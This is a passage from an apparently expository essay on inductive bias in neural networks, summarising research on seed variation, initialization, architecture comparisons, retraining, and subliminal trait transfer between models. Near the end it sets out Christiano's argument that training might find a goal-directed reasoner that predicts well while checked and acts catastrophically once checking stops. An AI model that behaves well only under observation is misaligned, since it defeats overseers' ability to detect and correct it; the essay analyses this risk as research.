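If f and g agree on every training input, each example fits both equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 2²⁰ even after a billion examples. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. If f and g differ on only one training input in ten million, the average odds still take about 139 million examples to fall below even.

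D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how often this happens in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data, such as skin photographs in which doctors have inked around the cancerous lesions. They argue that if misleading data explained all the failures, two identically trained models should fail in the same way.

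They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times with different seeds and different starting weights for the part added for fine-tuning. They tested both groups on artificially damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

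| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On some of the damaged images, accuracy varied more than ten times as much between copies as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images, but they were wrong on three out of four ObjectNet images, which also left them many ways to disagree.

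D'Amour and colleagues saw the same thing when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Five copies of BERT, an early language model, differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, and so did versions fine-tuned from the same copy. D'Amour and colleagues took the language results as a sign that the architecture doesn't force a network to learn such shortcuts.

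Variation between seeds is evidence against a prior that determines the answer to every open question. All 50 copies have the same architecture and optimizer, so where they disagree, this shared bias must leave several answers reasonably probable. The seed then helps determine which answer a copy gives. The similarities between copies are more relevant to a fixed component. ResNet-50 averages 19.7% on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the copies, so no ordinary change of seed makes it good at them. But the copies also share their training data, so this comparison can't separate the bias of the training process from the lack of pixelated training images.

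Choosing the best seed with a test doesn't reliably help either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the answer. For networks trained on MNIST digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 0.31. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they claim that one model beats another, because two seeds of the same model can also differ.

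### The size of the initial weights

Initialization is one part of the starting bias that researchers can vary on its own. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much a trained network's accuracy depends on the scale of its initial random weights. They trained ResNet-9, an image network with 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They used 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination, for 6,250 runs in total. For each training method, they averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale. They call the difference between the highest and lowest averages "initialization memory".

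With SGD using small steps and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. The networks at both scales classified at least 99.5% of their training images correctly, so the difference did not show up in training accuracy.

| Training method, with batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | 26.5 |
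| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD with steps ten times as large and strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The well-tuned recipe combined it with much larger steps, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and random flips and crops of the training images. This recipe reached the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

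Longer training alone made almost no difference. After 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, SGD with small steps still had a spread of about 26 points. Larger steps without weight decay helped much more with batches of 16 than with batches of 128.

A network with only two weights shows how the starting scale can last. Its output is abx, where x is the input and a and b are weights trained by gradient descent with very small steps. Each step changes a² and b² by almost the same amount, so a² − b² stays nearly constant. If the correct output is x, training that starts from a = 3 and b = 0 ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, while training that starts from a = 0.1 and b = 0 ends with both weights near 1. Both networks then compute the same function, but their weights still differ because of where they started, even after longer training.

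Weight decay shrinks the difference a² − b² by a factor of e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the sum of the step sizes. Das and colleagues found a similar threshold in ResNet-9, where the spread was still 17.4 points when λt was about 0.94 but fell below one point when λt was about 4.7. In the two-weight network, these values would leave 15% and less than 0.01% of the original difference. The noise from small batches also erodes the difference, but much more slowly when steps are small, because its effect depends on the square of the step size. Adam doesn't keep a² − b² constant in the first place, since it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Das and colleagues offer these rules as a way to organize their results and have not proved them for real networks.

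They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from these regularizing effects of training, not from the parameter-function map at initialization. Their main experiment can't settle this, because changing the scale of the weights probably does little to the map's bias in these networks. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard spread. Multiplying a layer's weights by 25 therefore leaves its output almost unchanged, and P(f) should be nearly the same at every scale. But the larger weights make the gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step changes them by a proportion 625 times smaller. The 26.5 points may mostly reflect this change in how SGD trains the network. In the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the scale of the weights did change P(f), and the difference survived training.

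A spread of zero means only that accuracy no longer depends on the initial scale. The architecture and the optimizer can still affect it. Das and colleagues compared ResNet-9 with a version that has the same number of weights but pools its signals differently. With Adam and batches of 16, accuracy hardly depended on the initial scale in either version, with spreads of 1.5 and 1.7 points. Yet the original scored about 83% and the modified version about 78%, whatever the scale. Part of this gap may arise because the modified version also fitted its training images less well. Retraining either version from new random weights would leave the gap in place.

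All these experiments used one family of image networks on one small dataset. Das and colleagues list language models as one of the most pressing cases to test next.

### Traces of the random seed

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained transformers thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded each model's most likely next token. A model without preferences would pick each of the about 50,000 possible tokens 0.002% of the time, but a version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights picked the same token for up to 10.2% of the sequences. The preferred token depended on the random seed. One seed produced a preference for token 23,062 at every sequence length tested, and another for token 20,694.

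The preference arises in two stages. Transformers apply activation functions to each token's signals that let positive values through and mostly block negative ones, so the outputs tend to lean in a common direction. Attention then averages signals over many tokens, which cancels much of the variation between them and preserves the common direction. In a simplified model, the similarity between the signals for two unrelated sequences rises from 0.31 after one activation layer to 0.98 after averaging over 128 tokens, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The initial weights determine the common direction, and therefore which token the model prefers.

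The effect was far weaker in a small model with the LLaMA-2 architecture, where the favourite token came up only six to nine times in 10,000 sequences.

To test whether the starting bias survives training, Li and colleagues trained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text. They gave each trained model and its initial version the same random inputs, then correlated the signals in their final hidden layers, from which the models predict tokens. The correlation was weak, but generally higher than between a trained model and another model's initial version. For all four seeds tested, statistical tests matched the trained model to its own initial version, with p-values of at most 0.003. No mismatched pair had a p-value below the team's threshold of 0.01, even though all the models had seen the same text in the same order.

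The evidence from Li and colleagues supports the claim that a faint statistical trace of the initial weights remains in the hidden signals after training. This is narrower than their own claim that the original token preference persists. They also matched LLaMA-2, which has 7 billion weights, with versions that other developers had trained further, on up to 500 billion tokens. Because they compared these versions with the finished LLaMA-2 and not with its initial weights, the result shows only that traces of the earlier model survive further training.

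These results are compatible with Das and colleagues' finding that good training recipes erase initialization memory. That study measured average accuracy on photographs like those in the training set, where errors raise the training loss and training therefore tends to correct them. Li and colleagues measured responses to random strings of tokens, which rarely occur in real text, so changing these responses would barely lower the training loss. Similarly, a Bayesian learner's odds between two functions don't change if both functions agree on all the training data. Average accuracy can also miss differences that individual responses reveal, because networks with equal average accuracy can still disagree about individual images, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did.

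A faint correlation in hidden signals probably has little effect on how a model reasons. Li and colleagues' study of attention sinks is more relevant to lasting bias because it concerns a behaviour that appears regardless of the random seed. Many trained language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token is meaningless. This may be because an untrained transformer averages the signals up to each position. An average of i independent signals has a spread proportional to 1/√i, so the signal at the first position has the largest spread before training begins.

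Li and colleagues trained small models with an added scaling step, a small change to the architecture that evens out this spread. In one version the attention sinks almost disappeared, and the model predicted text about as well as before. The scaling stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting imbalance from the effect of its continued presence. Either way, retraining the original architecture with a new seed would bring the sinks back.

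### Different architectures trained on the same text

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined how a language model's loss on general text relates to its loss on other text and on test questions. It compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which uses a running state of fixed size instead of attention, across more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. For a given architecture and training set, the checkpoints fell along a smooth curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, but replacing Llama with Mamba barely moved it. If architecture supplied a strong prior that data can't overrule, the two should have differed more after training on the same text.

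For example, the team trained models with about 420 million weights on roughly 8 billion tokens. When the models were trained on The Pile, a mixed collection of documents, their average loss on test questions was 4.70 for Mamba and 4.68 for Llama. When they were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the losses were 3.88 and 4.04. Switching the text changed Mamba's loss by 0.82, about five times the larger difference between the architectures, which was 0.16.

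The two architectures differ more on individual tests. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba and Llama had equal losses on held-out text from that collection, but on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. A slightly smaller pair of models showed a similar gap. After training on C4, another collection of web text, Llama had the lower loss on these questions at both sizes. After training on The Pile, Llama did better at the larger size and Mamba at the smaller.

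Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but they leave open whether models with equal losses behave similarly. Two models can have the same loss but make errors on different examples. They also found that optimizer settings had almost no effect, but this result covers only step sizes, schedules and weight decay with AdamW. They excluded the runs with plain Adam, most of which failed to converge.

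In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six copies each of a transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), all with 130 to 169 million weights. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order, regardless of architecture. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences that none of the models had seen. From step 80 to the end of training at step 4,000, the log probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different architectures.

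The models' predictions also changed in the same order during training. They first came to resemble simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues had seen the early part of this order in transformers, and it now appears in two other architectures.

A correlation of 0.93 is easier to reach than it may seem, because some words are thousands of times as common as others and any two models that have learned this will largely agree. After 80 steps the models had learned little beyond word frequencies. Word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The correlation also leaves about 14% of the variation in one model's predictions unexplained by the other's, and that remainder could include the cases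 where architecture matters.

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for such cases in much larger models. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B replaces some of its attention layers with recurrent ones. Both have about 7 billion weights, and their developers used closely matched data and training recipes. Li and Merrill gave the two models the same text and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the actual next tokens.

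The hybrid predicted most kinds of token slightly better. The natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token was higher by an average of 0.038 on nouns, verbs and other content words, and by 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of". For content words, that is a probability about 4% higher. The advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier passage, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

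This pattern matches what theory predicts for the two kinds of layer. Attention can look up any earlier token, which helps a model copy a phrase or find the bracket it has to close. A recurrent layer updates a running state with each token, which suits tasks such as tracking the values of variables as a program swaps them. Li and Merrill tested this with artificial texts in which 32 to 1,024 tokens separated a clue from the question that depended on it. The hybrid was better at remembering each person's role or each object's property, while the transformer was better at closing brackets.

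Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 shared much of their training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 6-trillion-token training run in which the hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with significantly fewer tokens. If two architectures could both compute the true function and differed only in the prior probability they gave it, ideal Bayesian learning would limit the total extra loss from the worse prior, and the average extra loss per token would shrink towards zero. But theory suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track every kind of changing state over arbitrarily long texts. Where that limit matters, training on more text can't remove the difference between the architectures.

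## Does retraining leave the learner's biases in place?

Continued training starts from the old weights, while retraining from scratch discards them. The old weights influence what the network learns next, much like a prior, so the same architecture can learn very differently depending on its earlier training.

### One network, two datasets

Let T(D, θ) be the weights that an optimizer produces when it starts from the weights θ and trains on the dataset D. Suppose a network has already trained on dataset A, and its developers now want it to learn from dataset B. They have two options:

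- Retraining from scratch gives T(B, θ₀), where θ₀ is a new random draw.
- Continued training gives T(B, θ_A), where θ_A = T(A, θ₀) are the weights that training on A produced.

An ideal Bayesian learner would use its posterior after A as its prior for B:

P(f | A, B) ∝ P(B | f) · P(f | A)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In continued training, θ_A takes the place of P(f | A), but it is a single setting of the weights rather than a probability for every function, and it preserves A less well.

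Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Dataset A has one example, with input (1, 0) and target output 3. Dataset B also has one, with input (1, 1) and target output 2. Training on A with gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at zero. Then retraining on B lowers both weights by the same amount, because both inputs are 1, and stops at 2.5 and −0.5.

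| Training | w₁, w₂ | Output for (1, 1), in B | Output for (1, 0), in A | Output for (1, −1), in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B from scratch | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B | 2.5, −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| A and B together | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three networks fit B perfectly. Training on B never changes w₁ − w₂, so a network that trained on A first will give 3 for (1, −1) however long training on B lasts. Its output for (1, 0) does change, from 3 to 2.5. A Bayesian learner would still give 3 for (1, 0), because it would still take the example in A into account. Continued training therefore keeps more of A than retraining from scratch does, but less than a Bayesian learner would.

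### Putting a prior into the starting weights

If old weights act like a prior, developers should be able to install a particular prior by choosing the earlier training. McCoy and Griffiths tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started with a Bayesian model that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations and gives a higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. In one such language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B.

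They transferred this preference to an LSTM by meta-learning, which here means a search for starting weights from which the network learns new languages quickly. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a language from the Bayesian model, then draw a training set D and a test set D′ of strings from that language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on D.
3. Measure the copy's error on D′.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would make a smaller error.

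In symbols, with L(θ; D′) for the error of weights θ on D′, the last step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(T(D, θ); D′)

Unlike ordinary gradient descent, this rule lowers the error that the weights will lead to after training, not their current error.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages held out of the meta-learning. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, whereas the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian model. The two LSTMs had the same architecture and learned each language by the same procedure, so the difference came from their starting weights.

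The gain on English was much smaller. The team used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The meta-trained network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. With a smaller network and one thirty-second of the text, the difference was larger, with scores of 51.2 and 57.4. The meta-trained network was also generally better at sentences with many nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". As with any prior, the effect was larger where the data was less informative.

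*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths's method gives the network a good starting point, not a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout, but the meta-trained network is fitted to the data alone once training begins. McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the small training sets that Well and colleagues examined. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network overfitted in all 56 languages. They also criticized the original score because it considers only the 25 most common strings. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the network could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian model had found the rule,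 which works for any number.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) reports that meta-learning on a single formal language is sometimes enough, which suggests that the network may acquire useful mechanisms instead of a general preference for simple languages.

These objections weaken the claim that the network copied the Bayesian model's prior. They don't affect the comparison between the two LSTMs, which learned differently from the same examples. The starting weights therefore supplied an inductive bias, as Bencomo and colleagues define it. But further training can gradually remove this bias, as it did with the output for (1, 0) in the two-weight example.

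### Artificial languages before natural ones

A simpler way to prepare the starting weights is to train a transformer on artificial data before ordinary text. Researchers call the first stage pre-pretraining. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close, though pairs may cross, as in "([)]". A model with a billion weights that started on about 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. Starting on random strings made a smaller model worse at English, so the structure of the brackets mattered.

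Hu and colleagues also examined what the smaller model had kept from the first stage. They identified the half of its attention heads (the units that look up earlier tokens) that best preserved its performance on brackets. After the model had trained on English, they switched off the other half. The model predicted English better than when they switched off heads at random, which suggests that it had reused the heads from the first stage.

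Two later studies report similar gains from other kinds of data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Lee, Han and colleagues used grids of cells that change step by step according to a local rule, with a new random rule for each sequence. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6% and sped up training by up to 1.6 times, in models with up to 3 billion weights. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues used the output of simple procedures such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. Their models needed only 55% of the usual natural-language data, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss. In tests on small transformers, the benefit mostly vanished when the team shuffled the weights within each layer after the procedural training. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the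 weights but destroys their arrangement, so better-scaled weights can't explain most of the benefit.

Attempts to repeat these results have been less encouraging. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on one of four bracket languages before one of six natural languages, with two ways of splitting text into tokens. They ran their smallest models with three random seeds for each of the 48 combinations. Training on brackets first helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the remaining 22, the result depended on the seed. English benefited most consistently, with gains across all three seeds in seven of its eight combinations.

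Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that the gain also depends on the initialization. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the spread of the initial weights that represent tokens from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and training on cellular automata first no longer helped. In a separate test, with the best initialization for each method, artificial data still helped when the model was trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, but not when it was trained on a billion. For a fixed amount of compute, using part of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss on natural language than using all of it on natural language.

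The gain disappears by a billion tokens, as one would expect of a prior about things a model can learn from English text itself. Stern and colleagues suggest that the models also forget what they learned first. A model's loss on brackets, cellular automata or code began to rise as soon as natural language replaced them. When the team instead spread the same material throughout training, the models kept the ability.

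A developer who wants a bias to last may do better to build it into the architecture than into the starting weights. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, tried both with the same bias, a pattern of attention that links the relevant inputs. In one of their tasks, the answer depends on whether two inputs match, and the training data leave out one of the four combinations of those inputs. When they built the pattern into the starting weights of the attention layers, the trained networks got every training case right and every omitted case wrong, as ordinary transformers did. When they added it as a separate mask on the attention scores, the networks got all the omitted cases right.

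In a second task, with three linked inputs, the mask gave 99% accuracy on the omitted cases. One method of preparing the starting weights averaged 59%, with large differences between seeds, and another stayed below 1%. Training can adjust the mask's values, so the mask is not completely fixed. It also requires someone to know in advance which inputs belong together. Even so, the comparison shows that training can remove a bias from one part of a network and preserve it in another.

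### When earlier training gets in the way

Starting from old weights can also make a network learn less well than starting from random ones. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image networks on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These "warm-started" networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained from random weights on the full dataset, but they did worse on new images. Shrinking the old weights and adding noise before training resumed removed most of the difference.

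Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. They prevented the decline by giving new random weights to a few little-used units at a time. Unlike a prior, which must make some functions more likely if it makes others less likely, loss of plasticity makes a network worse at learning new tasks in general.

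More recent work on language models describes a trade-off between keeping old structure and learning new data. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that even a weak incentive to keep early structure could stop models of up to a billion weights from learning later data, although they had enough capacity and the later data made up the majority. Without the incentive, some models lost most of what they had learned first. The optimizer also affects this trade-off, as Pascanu and colleagues found with Shampoo.

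### Drift back towards pretraining

Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on far less data to make it helpful or to stop it from answering dangerous requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models tend to stay close to their pretrained behaviour, and that they move back towards it quickly when further training opposes the fine-tuning. The paper calls this elasticity. The more thorough the fine-tuning had been, the faster the models moved back.

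The explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since better prediction allows shorter encoding. When further training disturbs the model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's compression of the fine-tuning data changes a thousand times as much as its compression of the pretraining data, so the effects of fine-tuning are lost first.

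Retraining may not completely remove the effects of earlier fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests in which researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, then trained it in the opposite direction until its behaviour scored the same as before fine-tuning. The model still gave the original fine-tuning data a higher probability than the untouched model did, and the difference generally grew with the amount of fine-tuning. It also relearned the behaviour faster when the original fine-tuning had been more extensive. A pull towards pretraining can't account for these effects, so each stage of training seems to leave some effect on the model.

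Pretraining may have a more lasting effect than later training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove with later training than the other way round.

Behaviour can also change well before the internal representations behind it do. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on transformers that had learned an artificial grammar with several layers of rules. When fine-tuned on text that used only some of the rules, the models soon stopped using the others in their output. Their internal representations of those other rules stayed intact at first and faded much more slowly, as the weights drifted. Models trained on natural language showed a similar pattern.

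This complicates the evidence from Stern and colleagues, who judged what models had retained by their loss on the artificial data. A model can do badly on brackets and still have the attention heads it developed for them. But those heads give the model a useful bias only if they help with English, and Stern and colleagues found no benefit with a billion tokens of English.

### Traits that pass through numbers

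The same training data can have different effects on networks with different starting weights, as in experiments on "subliminal learning". Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to name the teacher's animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

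It did not appear between models that had started from different initial weights, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. In outline, suppose that teacher and student both start from θ₀, and that a little training moves the teacher's weights by Δ. The teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, its weights move by

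δ = ηJᵀJΔ

and the overlap between the two movements is

δ · Δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the two models receive. A student that starts elsewhere has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only one small step, and real fine-tuning takes many.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters, using two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose members differ in their initial weights or their pretraining data. For each teacher-student pairing, the table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The number after the slash is the median rise in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the text for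 Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data | 97% / 35.3 | 86% / 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% / 6.0 | 37% / 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% / 1.9 | 48% / 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% / 0.8 | 37% / 2.5 |

In every row, preferences passed between models more often than chance would explain, even between the two families, which have different architectures. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their initial weights for this to happen. But transfer was far stronger when the two models shared everything. Sharing initial weights but not data order gave a much smaller effect in Pythia and no advantage in OLMo. The advantage seems to come mostly from the pretrained weights and less from the random initial weights.

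The advantage also depends on what the student is trained on. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, rather than on lists of numbers, students that shared the teacher's starting point had no consistent advantage.

Keeping a student close to its starting weights can strengthen the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when fine-tuning could change all the weights, and 87% of the time under the tightest limit with LoRA, a common method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. Penalties on large changes to the weights had a similar effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions,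 and that the simple way to fit these numbers is to acquire the teacher's preference. LoRA is not essential, since they also got transfer without it when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues got transfer with plain SGD.

### What each kind of retraining keeps

Retraining that continues from a model's old weights can leave more in place than the biases of the architecture and optimizer. The weights can also keep attention heads from an earlier task, representations of rules that the model no longer uses, and a tendency to draw one lesson rather than another from a list of numbers. A developer who fine-tunes a model and sees the intended change in behaviour can't conclude that the earlier bias has gone.

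The architecture also matters less than the claim implies. McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to set an LSTM's initial weights, which changed how efficiently it learned by a factor of about ten without altering its design. The architecture does limit which biases the weights can hold. The same meta-learning worked less well on transformers, probably because they are worse at some of the operations used to build the artificial languages. Within those limits, how a network generalizes also depends on its initial weights, so it can't be predicted from the architecture and optimizer alone.

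Retraining from scratch removes the old weights, which makes them a poor candidate for a fixed component. But the new model may still learn some of its predecessor's biases if the old model helps write the training data. Tang and colleagues found that preferences could pass through number lists to a model with different initial weights and a different architecture, though only weakly. Ordinary text may transmit preferences more strongly. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher's preferences passed to unrelated models through answers to everyday instructions, even after researchers had filtered out every mention of the subject. Readers could often still find faint traces of the preference in those answers, so better filtering might reduce the transfer.

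## Does the learner's bias decide how the trained system reasons and what it values?

Learning from a prompt shows that a trained language model's explicit prior doesn't have to resemble the bias of the process that trained it. A model given five solved examples of an unfamiliar task can often solve a sixth without any change to its weights. The optimizer isn't involved in that step, and the model generalizes from the examples using a bias it acquired during training.

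### A crude prior that finds a better one

In a companion essay to *Learning the prior*, also from 2020, Christiano argued that a learner with a crude prior may end up finding a program that contains a better one. The argument starts from universal priors, which give some probability to every computer program and less to longer ones. If P is a universal prior and Q is any other prior that a computer can calculate, there is a constant c such that

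P(x) > c · Q(x)

for every possible sequence of data x. With enough data, a universal prior therefore never does much worse than any rival. With limited data the constant matters a great deal, because it can be astronomically small.

Christiano's example is a universal prior based on a terrible programming language, in which a program does nothing interesting unless every character appears ten times in a row. Suppose a good predictor of the data takes 10,000 characters in a sensible language, and an interpreter for that language takes 1,000. The predictor would take 100,000 characters if written directly in the terrible language. Writing the interpreter first takes 10,000 characters, and the predictor then takes its normal 10,000, for a total of 20,000. Since probability falls exponentially with length, nearly all of it goes to the version with the interpreter, so the learner ends up using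 the sensible language even though it started with the terrible one.

An intelligent agent could improve on a random program in the same way, by thinking about which worlds are likely before it sees any data. For instance, it could rule out worlds without observers, which would raise the probability it gives the real world. If a short program can specify such an agent, the universal prior may give more weight to predicting the data through the agent than to predicting them directly. Christiano thought the same could happen in neural networks, and that the simplest programs with good priors would be goal-directed, since they would be trying to predict well.

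That could cause two problems. First, agents with many different goals would predict well while someone is checking, so training might find one whose real goal is something else and which behaves catastrophically once the checking stops. Second, the learned prior might work badly on questions that matter to people but whose answers no one can check. An AI with simpler goals might never need to answer those questions, which would give it a competitive advantage over one that serves people. Christiano considered both problems huge obstacles in theory but was unsure how serious they would be in practice. The proposed remedy was to give the outer learner a prior good enough that nothing it learns could predictably beat it.

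Results from real networks support the first half of the argument well. They include prompt learning and McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM, which learned new languages from about a tenth of the usual data. But neither case involves a system with goals of its own, so neither supports the second half. A network also differs from a universal prior. Its fixed number of layers limits the programs it can run in a single pass, although a model that writes out its reasoning can run longer ones. And gradient descent has to reach an agent with a better prior by small steps that each lower the error, rather than by searching through all programs.

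### Which of the two is the prior?

Suppose training could produce any of several reasoners, each with its own explicit prior. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the answer y to a new question x after training on the data D then depends on both levels:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, M) · P(M | D)

The sum runs over the reasoners M that training might produce. The bias of the training process affects P(M | D), the probability that training on data D produces reasoner M, while the reasoner's own prior affects P(y | x, M), the probability that it gives answer y to question x.

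Suppose a network could learn to reason like either of the two urn agents from the first section. One assumes a fixed chance of red and answers 4/11, and the other assumes that the urn runs out and answers 7/11. The training data contain no urns and fit both agents equally well, but the training process makes the first agent 1,000 times as likely. An ideal learner would average the two answers, weighted by these odds, and get 0.3639, almost exactly 4/11. A network would more likely become one agent or the other, and the odds would then no longer affect its answers. It would forecast with that agent's explicit prior and use the same prior to check its own forecasts.

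This changes the argument that the fixed component lies in the architecture and optimizer. Their bias helps determine which reasoner training produces, but that reasoner then reflects using its own prior. A poor bias in the learner can still produce a good reasoner, as the interpreter example shows, and a bias that works well on average can produce a reasoner with bad assumptions about matters the data barely cover. Even with complete knowledge of how SGD selects functions, we would still have to find out what the trained system assumes.

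### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is a useful test of how the two levels are related, because philosophers have stated rival sets of assumptions exactly and the rivals agree about most choices. Their best-known disagreement is over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which uses the standard amounts, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

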